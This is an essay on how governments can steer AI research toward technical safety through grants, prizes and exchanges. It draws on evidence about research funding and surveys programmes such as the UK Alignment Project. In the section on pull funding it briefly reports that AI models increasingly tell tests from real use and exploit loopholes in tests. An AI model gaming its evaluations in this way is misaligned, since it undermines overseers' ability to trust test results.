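# Prizes, public funding and research exchanges as government tools for directing AI research toward technical safety

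## What would a government be steering, and with which tools?

Technical safety research is research on making AI systems reliable, understandable, controllable and resistant to misuse. Universities and AI companies do most of it, and it makes up a small part of AI research. A government that wants more of it can pay for the work in advance, reward results afterward, or help researchers and their methods move between institutions and countries. Governments have long used these tools in science policy, and the main argument for using them here is that companies will not pay for enough safety research themselves.

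Technical safety includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It excludes policy work, such as drafting rules for AI companies, and ethics work, such as arguing about what fairness requires.

### Safety research and capability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out which processes inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, produce its answers. The network learns these processes from data during training, so no programmer wrote them. A developer who understood them could check, for example, whether the network had reached a correct answer for a bad reason.

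Robustness testing looks for the conditions under which a system fails. One common method is red-teaming, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as an exercise in which people or automated systems attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weak points. A red team can tailor its attacks to the system being tested, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. But a red team can miss weaknesses, particularly if it has little time or limited access, so finding none does not show that the system has none.

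A harder problem arises when the system is better at a task than the people who supervise it. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people could judge work they could not have done and cannot easily check, such as a very long computer program. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) defines capability research as training stronger models and testing better methods, and safety research as work that makes those models less likely to cause harm. Both need the same chips, so computing time used for one is unavailable for the other.

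In practice, safety research overlaps with research that makes AI systems more powerful. The degree to which safety research also has this effect is called its capability spillover. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers people prefer. This makes a chatbot less likely to produce harmful text, but also makes it a better product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites the technique as safety work that companies have refined extensively and still rely on in their most advanced systems. A government that pays for safety research therefore cannot rely on a project's label alone, and Gan points out that outsiders can detect and count computing power more easily than they can tell which kind of research it serves.

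### How small the field is

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts safety publications worldwide. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312%, but safety still accounted for only about 2% of all AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. Newer national figures from ETO, for 2019 to 2024, imply a world total of roughly 55,000 to 58,000 articles.

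These numbers depend heavily on what ETO counts as safety research. There was no accepted definition, so ETO wrote a deliberately broad one. It covers research to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes robustness, explainability and alignment, but also undesired bias, user training and human-computer interaction. It usually excludes articles on making AI more accurate or efficient in general, even though accuracy affects reliability somewhat.

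ETO calls its count of 45,000 articles an estimate. The count comes from a classifier, and nobody read every article to check it. Analysts at Georgetown first labelled a sample by hand. ETO then developed rules of thumb, based on keywords and clues such as the year of publication, and kept the rules for which at least 74% of the flagged articles concerned safety. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained the classifier on those labels, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its database. The classifier sometimes flags articles that do not meet the definition, which inflates the count. But the count also omits articles that appeared only in Chinese and research that companies never published.

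Counting only alignment work in the narrow sense gives a far lower total. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. The safety category covered only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and excluded general robustness work. It contained 2,182 papers. The annual number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The 6.4% can't be compared directly with ETO's 2%, because Silva's base is a small set of prestigious conferences and ETO's is the AI literature at large.

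Of Silva's safety papers, 761 were on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming and 113 on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight therefore accounted for about one in every 600 papers at these conferences. Only 28 papers dealt mainly with any of these four topics: controlling untrustworthy systems, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Conference papers leave out companies' private work, but a government that wanted openly published research on these problems would be starting from very little.

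Silva meant the count as a criticism. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and about 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category from the start. Even so, whoever writes the eligibility rules for a safety programme also decides which harms it will study. Researchers are divided along similar lines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, and that a handful of authors connect the two communities.

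Headcounts are less reliable than paper counts. *PSA*, a June 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong by two people who work on AI safety, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They later replaced the post's original title, which they called unnecessarily provocative, and acknowledged that much other safety work serves the same end less directly. One commenter estimated that probably a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", including those who study current models with interpretability or red-teaming. The disagreement is mostly about whether such work will carry over to much more capable systems. The commenter's figure is an informed guess with no published tally behind it, and anyone compiling one would have to decide how to count the many researchers who divide their time.

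### Why companies might pay for too little

A field can be small without being underfunded. The economic argument that AI safety research is underfunded begins with who benefits from it. Suppose a company could develop a method for detecting deception in AI systems at a cost of $10 million. The method would be worth $6 million to the company, $12 million to rivals once they had copied it, and $20 million to members of the public who buy from none of these companies. The research would be worth nearly four times its cost, but the company would lose $4 million on it. Economists call the benefits that go to others spillovers. As Trout notes, they find spillovers more often with intangible assets such as algorithms than with other assets, and safety research is mostly intangible.

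The $10 million is also a fixed cost, the same whether one company or twenty use the method, and the company must spend it before anyone knows whether the method works. Spillovers and upfront costs together are the standard justification for public research grants. Trout concedes that the argument fits some safety research badly, since much of it consists of small improvements to established techniques. The argument fits exploratory work better, and there is plenty of that left to do. When Trout wrote in 2025, the science of controlling untrustworthy AI systems was about a year old. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also recommends compulsory insurance but still calls public grants essential.

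Competition also rewards speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the worked example, three laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories chose that pace. The exercise shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

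Public money can compensate for spillovers and upfront costs, but it does not remove the reward for speed. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of AI development.

The main objection to all this is that companies already have commercial reasons to make their products safe. Trout accepts much of this objection. Chatbots that present invented claims as fact put off customers, and a company that fixed this would gain a large advantage, so companies surely spend heavily on the problem without any subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalises the argument. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build services on it. A travel agency, for example, loses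 reputation when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, and it can make such accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. Fewer accidents lower its costs, which helps it win sales from rivals. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits.

That result is weaker than it may look, because firms can spend more on safety than is best for the industry and still spend less than is best for the public. Even in Tsoy's account, the provider of the underlying model may spend too little, because the access fees it negotiates recover only part of what its safety work is worth to downstream firms. Tsoy's analysis also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

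The reply to the objection concerns exactly those risks. Customers notice when a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but not when an already unlikely disaster becomes less likely. A company therefore gains little business by reducing that risk, and a young company under pressure to raise revenue has more urgent uses for the money. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. This evidence is consistent with a serious shortfall but does not measure one. Companies are also doing something about the risks of advanced models. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing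 them in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

If the reply is right, it narrows the case for public money. A subsidy for research to stop chatbots from inventing facts would mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway. The stronger candidates for funding are problems whose solutions no buyer would notice, such as scalable oversight of future systems.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

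Spillovers explain why there might be too little safety research, but not why a government should hurry. For that, advocates turn to an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development, which holds that a society should try to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection is ready when the danger comes. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters most, and a government could improve that order without slowing anything down.

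Gan gives the idea a mathematical form. Let F be the capability of the most advanced AI, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is then

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed at which F rises)] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of each further increase in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Knowledge gained earlier is worth more because more of the danger is still to come.

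Gan also models a laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, with most of the extra effort at the beginning. In the model, every new capability arrives on the same date as before, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a less pessimistic starting point. The starting probabilities are inputs to the model. The result depends mostly on another assumption, which some safety researchers doubt, that what researchers learn from today's systems will keep protecting people from much stronger ones.

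### Push funding, pull funding and exchanges

Push funding is support that a government gives before the result is known, such as grants, fellowships and free computing time. It covers upfront costs, so researchers can start work without a backer who expects a profit. To use it well, a government has to know in advance which people and lines of research are promising.

Pull funding is money a government pays only when someone delivers a result. With an inducement prize, the government announces a reward for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. With an advance market commitment, it commits itself, before a product exists, to buying one that meets a set standard. In the example of the $10 million method, a $5 million prize would turn the company's loss into a small profit if the company were sure of winning. To use pull funding, the government must know in advance what success looks like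 and how to test for it, but not who will succeed or how. That is difficult in AI safety. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test itself.

A research exchange is an organised way to move researchers, results or test methods between institutions or countries. It is meant to spread the benefits of research beyond those who paid for it, and these spillovers are what discourage private companies from funding research. The government has to know in advance who has knowledge that others lack, and how much of that knowledge would also help a rival build more powerful systems.

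## Does research money change what scientists work on?

Grants, prizes and exchanges can increase safety research only if some people do work they would not otherwise have done. Economists call this extra work a programme's additionality. A grant to someone who would have done the same project with other money has no additionality, however good the project is. Most of the evidence on how scientists respond to money comes from medicine, where one American agency keeps detailed records of who applied for what. There is much less evidence on AI researchers.

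### The price of a change of topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects, but the NIH also issues targeted calls that each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. NIH staff told Myers that they often design the calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. A government that wanted more work on scalable oversight would similarly be trying to fill a gap in research.

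Myers first measured how far each scientist's earlier work was from the topic of each funding call. An algorithm compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers, and scored two documents as similar when both made heavy use of the same rare topics. Myers then looked at who applied. If scientists far from a call's topic apply only when the sum on offer is large, their choices show how much money it takes to get them to change topics.

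Rivals complicate this. A large sum attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's odds, so a scientist might stay out of a rich call because of the competition and not because of the topic. Myers therefore predicted how many others would enter each call and included that number in the estimate:

chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money + d × expected number of rivals

Comparing b with c shows how much money it takes to offset a given loss of similarity. If the last term were left out, scientists would appear far less responsive to money than they are.

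Even with the correction, scientists respond weakly to funding. Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) give an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding shifts a scientist's topic by about 1%. A shift of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funding. Myers estimated the cost of that shift at an extra $1 million a year and called it "qualitatively small" in the abstract of a 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a shift of that size is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

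Scientists need more money to make larger changes of topic. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would need an expected award of about $4 million to change topic by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. Because this is an expected value, a scientist with a one-in-four chance of winning would need the award to be $16 million.

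Part of the cost of changing topic is equipment, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory routinely costs over $100,000. Scientists who switch also leave behind specialised knowledge and the ability to tell a good idea from a bad one, and many prefer the work they already do. Yet Myers knew of no grant meant to let a laboratory change its focus, and funders almost always expect papers.

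These are averages, but a funder can recruit scientists who are already close to the topic, and they are largely the ones who apply. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that, in the NIH data, being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. The scientists who are cheapest to attract are therefore also the most likely to have been doing something similar already.

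### Whether the change lasts

Applying for a grant does not necessarily change a scientist's research. To test the effect of winning one, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of NIH budget limits unrelated to the proposals' quality. NIH reviewers judge proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes that mostly specialise in particular diseases, so a good proposal can fail because its institute is short of money that year.

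Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the goals of the call. Myers wrote in 2019 that both effects faded after four to five years. In the 2024 slides, the answer to whether redirections persist is "yes", without specifying for how long. Both can be true if the change outlasts the grant and then fades, but a funder that wants a permanent shift should not count on one from a single award.

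Measured by the number of papers, the targeted calls did at least as well as the NIH's open competitions. Myers suggests that the productivity of the scientists the calls attracted may more than offset their extra cost. Awards under the calls were larger and easier to win, which helps explain why productive scientists were willing to change topics.

Losing funding can also lead scientists to change topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studies American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. As relations between the two countries worsened, these scientists had more trouble getting funding and tended to change topics. Those who stayed closer to their old topics lost more funding. Political suspicion may have influenced them as much as money did, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary budget cut would affect scientists'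 choice of topic.

### Money that turns into higher pay

Extra funding can also produce little extra research because it makes researchers more expensive. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes on salaries. The number of trained researchers changes slowly, so when a government spends more, employers bid against each other for the same people.

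Goolsbee used survey data on American scientists' wages and found that federal research spending raised their pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the findings, points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. This makes a general boom in engineers' pay a less likely explanation. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts also have to pay the higher wages, so they can afford less research of their own. This is one form of crowding out, in which public money displaces work that others would have paid for.

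The data are old, but newer estimates also show that the supply of researchers responds little to pay. *Defensive Hiring* puts the elasticity at 0.17 for 1970 to 1995 and 0.07 for 1996 to 2019. At the later figure, a 10% pay rise increases the number of researchers by only 0.7%.

A small field can grow by drawing people from a large one. A safety programme of a few hundred researcher-years is too small to raise pay across AI, and it could recruit from a much larger pool of machine-learning researchers. But if it hires only people who already work on alignment, of whom there may be only a few hundred, it could easily bid up their pay. It could also fail to enlarge the field, for example if a university uses a grant to hire someone away from a company's safety team and the company does not replace them.

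When companies raise pay for machine-learning researchers, a public funder must pay more for each year of a researcher's time or settle for people the companies did not hire. Some scientists will accept lower pay for work they prefer, but in AI a company may also offer better research conditions, because experiments on large models need computing power that a university may not have. A grant that covers only a salary does not provide that computing power.

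### Freedom to take risks

Funders can use money to draw scientists to a chosen topic, or they can let scientists choose their own and give them time to fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) compared the two approaches in the life sciences. At the time, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, supported its investigators for five years, often renewed the support, and, as MIT News reports, urged them to take risks. Standard NIH grants had shorter review cycles, set deliverables in advance, and were hard to renew after a failure.

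HHMI picks outstanding scientists, who would probably do better than most NIH grantees whatever their funding. According to Slate, the economists therefore compared HHMI investigators chosen between 1993 and 1995 with winners of other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the HHMI group, then compared how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in more novel directions. They also produced more papers with little impact, as one would expect from people taking more risks.

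The blog Nintil calls the effect huge, "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that a scheme for a narrow elite would work on a larger scale. Weighting can adjust for a scientist's past record, but not for any promise that HHMI's selectors saw beyond that record. HHMI's support was also larger, longer and freer, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

To separate the effects of a grant's size and length, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered a nationally representative sample of American professors a hypothetical grant, varied both at random, and asked how it would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Professors offered larger grants more often said they would expand existing projects, while those offered smaller ones more often chose work less related to their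 current research. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30% changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points.

The professors were answering questions about hypothetical grants, and they may not know how a real one would change their work. Still, the experiment removes the selection problem that makes the HHMI result hard to interpret. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. Professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year, so small, long grants would mostly appeal to an unusual minority.

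The HHMI result is also of limited use to a government trying to steer research, because freedom led scientists away from their old topics but not toward any topic that HHMI had chosen. A safety programme could select people who want to work on alignment and then leave them alone, but the selection, rather than the freedom, would direct the research toward alignment.

### AI researchers and new entrants

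Myers's cost estimates come from biomedicine and may be too high for AI. A machine-learning researcher who moves to interpretability can use most of the same programming skills and has no animal laboratory to replace. Switching topics is therefore plausibly cheaper in AI, but none of these studies estimates the cost.

The closest evidence comes from the rise of deep learning, the neural-network methods behind today's leading AI systems. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that machine-learning researchers who stuck to their existing topics during that change had less success later, and that this penalty grew gradually over a decade. Yet previously successful scientists and large, established teams adapted more slowly, because their existing lines of research still produced results. The most obvious candidates for a large grant may therefore be among the hardest to redirect.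 A funder that wants new people in safety may do better with less established researchers, but the HHMI study sampled elite scientists, so it offers little guidance on how others would use long, open-ended support.

Doctoral places go to people who do not yet have much expertise to give up. They are slower than grants, which can put an experienced researcher to work within months, because a student who starts in 2026 will probably not finish before about 2030. But they add to the supply of researchers that grants draw on, provided that the students would not have trained in the field anyway.

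Changing discipline early in a career also has drawbacks. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who change discipline are already at a disadvantage when they apply for a doctorate. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. Those who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A physicist who wants a doctorate in AI safety might face similar obstacles, though a computer scientist would be making a smaller move. If the finding about recommendations also holds for AI safety, a funder could pay established safety researchers to supervise short projects by outsiders, which would give the outsiders some training and a credible referee.

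### Relabelling

Since changing topic is hard, the easiest way to win a targeted grant is often to describe existing work in the funder's terms. Someone who already studies why image classifiers fail on blurred pictures can truthfully call that work safety research under a broad definition such as ETO's. The grant may then pay for useful work without moving anyone into the field.

In Myers's data, the distance between a scientist's earlier papers and a funding call did not match, one for one, the distance between those papers and the scientist's application. Applicants may have interpreted the call to suit their own work. But the mismatch could also arise because calls and grant applications are different kinds of text, so it is at most a hint that applicants did this.

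A government can make it harder for researchers to relabel existing work by defining the topic narrowly. A call for work on deception by AI systems leaves less room for general robustness research than a call for "trustworthy AI" does. But fewer researchers already work near a narrow topic, so the funder has to pay more to attract others. A narrow call therefore changes what each winner works on more than a broad call does, but it gets fewer applications and may not attract enough good ones.

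### How much extra research could £27 million buy?

An illustrative calculation shows how these effects combine. The UK-led Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for 180 researcher-years at an assumed £150,000 each. If 40% of that work would have happened anyway, 108 researcher-years are additional. If the new demand also raises costs by 10%, the number falls to 108 ÷ 1.1, or about 98, and each additional researcher-year costs £275,000.

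The table shows how many additional researcher-years the same budget buys under other assumptions.

| Share of work that would have happened anyway | No rise in costs | Costs rise by 10% | Costs rise by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 144 | 131 | 111 |
| 40% | 108 | 98 | 83 |
| 70% | 54 | 49 | 42 |

Only the budget is known. The £150,000 is an assumption, and would be too low for a project that needs a lot of computing power. The 40% is a guess. Myers's comparison of winners and losers is evidence that targeted grants change some research, but it doesn't give the share of funded work that would have happened anyway, let alone for AI. Goolsbee's findings support the idea that costs rise, and the low elasticities in *Defensive Hiring* make it more plausible. The 10% is still a guess, because both studies concern much larger labour markets than AI safety. Over the ranges in the table, the share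 that would have happened anyway changes the answer far more than the rise in costs does, so the guess about that share seems to deserve more attention.

Myers's estimates are much gloomier if applied directly. At $1.30 to the pound, £27 million is about $35 million. If moving each scientist by 30% took an expected $4 million, the whole budget could move about nine. Those scientists run laboratories, so each would bring other people along, and AI researchers may well be cheaper to move. But the comparison suggests that a programme of this size should look mainly for newcomers and researchers already close to safety, rather than try to buy large changes of direction from senior scientists in distant fields.

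### What a funder should measure

A funder could replace the guess of 40% with an estimate, but only if it starts collecting data before it makes the first award. For each person on a funded project, it should record what they worked on before and who employed them, since a researcher who comes from another safety team may leave a gap there. It should also count the new entrants, meaning people who had never published on safety. The definition of safety needs to stay fixed, because loosening it would add new entrants to the count without anyone changing what they work on.

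To measure how many researchers a grant drew into a topic, the funder has to track the applicants it rejected as well as the winners, since some winners would have moved without the grant. Suppose that three years after the decision, 60% of winners are working on the topic of the call, and so are 35% of rejected applicants whose proposals scored almost as well. The grant then accounts for roughly 25 percentage points, and reporting only the 60% would make its effect look more than twice as large as it was. Where proposals are too close to rank, the funder could choose among them by lottery, which would make the winners and rejected applicants in that group comparable.

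Writing a proposal may change what rejected applicants work on. Mancuso and Broström (2023) address this possibility in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, a study of targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They compare winners and rejected applicants with similar scientists in the same fields who never applied. If rejected applicants move toward the topic and non-applicants do not, the call may have influenced more than its winners, although applicants may already have been moving toward the topic.

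The funder can then use the later papers of all three groups to check whether anyone's research changed. An algorithm can compare these papers with each person's earlier work and with the text of the call, but it can misclassify new vocabulary as new research. Experts should read a sample without knowing who won and judge whether the methods and questions differ from the researcher's earlier work. Because the effect Myers found faded after four to five years, the funder should keep checking for more than five years.

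## What have governments promised and paid for AI safety research?

The best-known target for safety spending is a third of AI research budgets. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI scientists proposed it to large technology companies and public funders in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. No government seems to have adopted it. Several governments do fund safety research, but mostly through programmes worth tens of millions of pounds or less. Their announcements are hard to compare because the totals often mix cash with computing credits, or safety research with other AI spending.

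### What the scientists asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, had asked for the same share some months earlier. In its Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) called AI safety a global public good that deserved public and private investment. The participants wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

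A funder could claim to meet these targets without changing much. Governance research counts toward the government share in the Oxford statement, and work on ethical use counts in the *Science* article, so neither target requires a third for technical safety. Funders could also dispute what counts as part of the budget. If a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research, including $2 billion on computing power, a third is $1 billion with computing included but only $333 million without it. The company could also count reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it would pay for anyway, as safety work.

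A later IDAIS meeting, in Venice, produced a different proposal, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which mainly addresses states. It calls for a series of global funds for safety and verification research. States, philanthropists and companies would support the funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research, though the statement gives no percentage. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, a summary of the statement, says the verification research should produce techniques that let states rigorously check developers' claims about their systems. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed the proposals in full and described them as the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists from East and West.

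ETO's database of AI policy documents lists the Venice statement as "enacted", but this means only that IDAIS issued it. The statement binds no government, and no global fund of the kind it describes seems to exist.

### The Alignment Project

The closest thing to such a fund is the Alignment Project, an international grant programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and several philanthropic funders.

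In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and three other funders joined. The £12 million in new money raised the total to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million but gives no other partner's share.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the programme's two research goals. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the other is to design systems that do not attempt them. The institute also accepts non-technical proposals that serve these goals, so the £27 million is an upper limit on what the programme spends on technical safety research.

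Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit a short expression of interest. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, staff judged these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the timetable allowed one week for this stage, so the first screening must have been quick.

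The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and gave each team a research sponsor, a staff member who helped improve the plan and budget over about four weeks. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, because they might have argued for projects they had helped shape. Sixty teams won funding, about 7% of the original applicants but nearly 60% of the shortlist, so most of the selection took place in the quick first stage. The 41 shortlisted teams that lost would be a useful comparison group for measuring what the grants changed.

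The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winning projects are in eight countries. One belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, which is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can read. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute's rules include conflict-of-interest checks, which matter because the field is small and the people best able to judge proposals often want grants themselves.

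In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also check whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, so the project could also advance AI capabilities.

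#### Terms of the grants

Grants from the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get cloud computing credits and regular advice from the institute's researchers. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute is the funder. The programme pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, and the institute makes advance payments only in exceptional circumstances. A university can usually cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle to.

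Companies can apply too, but they may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in which case the investor takes a share of the company. Universities own whatever they invent with the money, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it.

The programme is open to newcomers from other fields, but less open to people without research experience. In its grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" alignment, but told applicants that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. It does not pay for training. Doctoral students can work on a project, but they cannot lead one unless their university employs them. These rules suit established researchers from other fields, such as an economist who wants to try an alignment problem, but do much less to train new researchers.

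#### The second round

In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute promised a second round that summer. By mid-August, the institute's project website, *The Alignment Project*, said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes, but it gave no date or sum for them and did not explain the change.

The money may have run out. In February the government described the £27 million as "available" for alignment research. By August the institute said all of it had been awarded in the first round, an average of about £450,000 for each of 60 projects. If so, a second round would have needed new contributions. Whatever the reason, researchers who spent the spring preparing applications had nothing to apply to, and scientists have less reason to move into alignment if funding may disappear after one round.

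### Other grant programmes

The institute had run smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. Its first, for research on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI failures, made 20 awards of up to £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Those awards cost at most £4 million in total. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI misuse and attacks on AI systems. The institute asks applicants to the fund for research that would not otherwise happen, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants can easily claim to meet this requirement, known as additionality, but the institute cannot easily check whether they do.

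Programmes elsewhere differ in what they pay for as well as in size.

| Programme | Sum announced | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, UK | £59 million | Several years | Research on mathematical safety guarantees |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | $10.9 million in the first awards, 2023 | Multi-year grants | Academic research on the safety of systems that learn from data |
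| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | The institute's work, including research through CIFAR |
| European Commission tender, 2025 | About €9 million | Fixed contracts | Technical help with testing general-purpose AI |
| South Korean pledge, 2024 | $7.2 million | Four years | Research on the risks of AI-generated content |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | S$50 million | From 2022 | Research on trustworthy technology |

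Safeguarded AI is the largest of these research programmes. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, runs it to find out whether mathematical proof can guarantee that an AI system stays within set limits. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, the use of proof to check that software meets its specification, and on the abstract mathematics behind it. The Alignment Project funds many unrelated ideas, whereas ARIA has concentrated on one. Many of ARIA's projects could therefore disappoint together if nobody can describe the outside world precisely enough for such proofs, but if someone can, the result would be worth more than a small improvement to an existing method.

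In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of academic science outside medicine, set up Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. In July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. This was an instruction to agencies with no budget attached, so it should not count as funding until an agency announces awards.

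Canada's institute funds research at home and is also a partner in the Alignment Project, so a total of world spending on safety could count the same Canadian money twice. ARIA is also a partner, so its money could be counted twice too.

The European tender pays for specified technical work for regulators, so researchers have less freedom to choose the question than they would with a grant. The Korean pledge is for detecting and preventing harm from AI-generated content, which is a small part of technical safety.

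Singapore's Digital Trust Centre took on the additional role of AI safety institute in 2024, two years after the government set it up, so the S$50 million was not new money for AI safety. Singapore has also helped set research priorities. Euronews (2025) reports that leading AI companies and representatives of 11 countries attended the conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers how to assess AI systems, make them trustworthy and control them. An agreed list can keep funders from all choosing the same topic, but it does not fund the research. Japan, too, has so far been more visible for guidance than for grants. Its safety institute, founded in 2024, has published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems.

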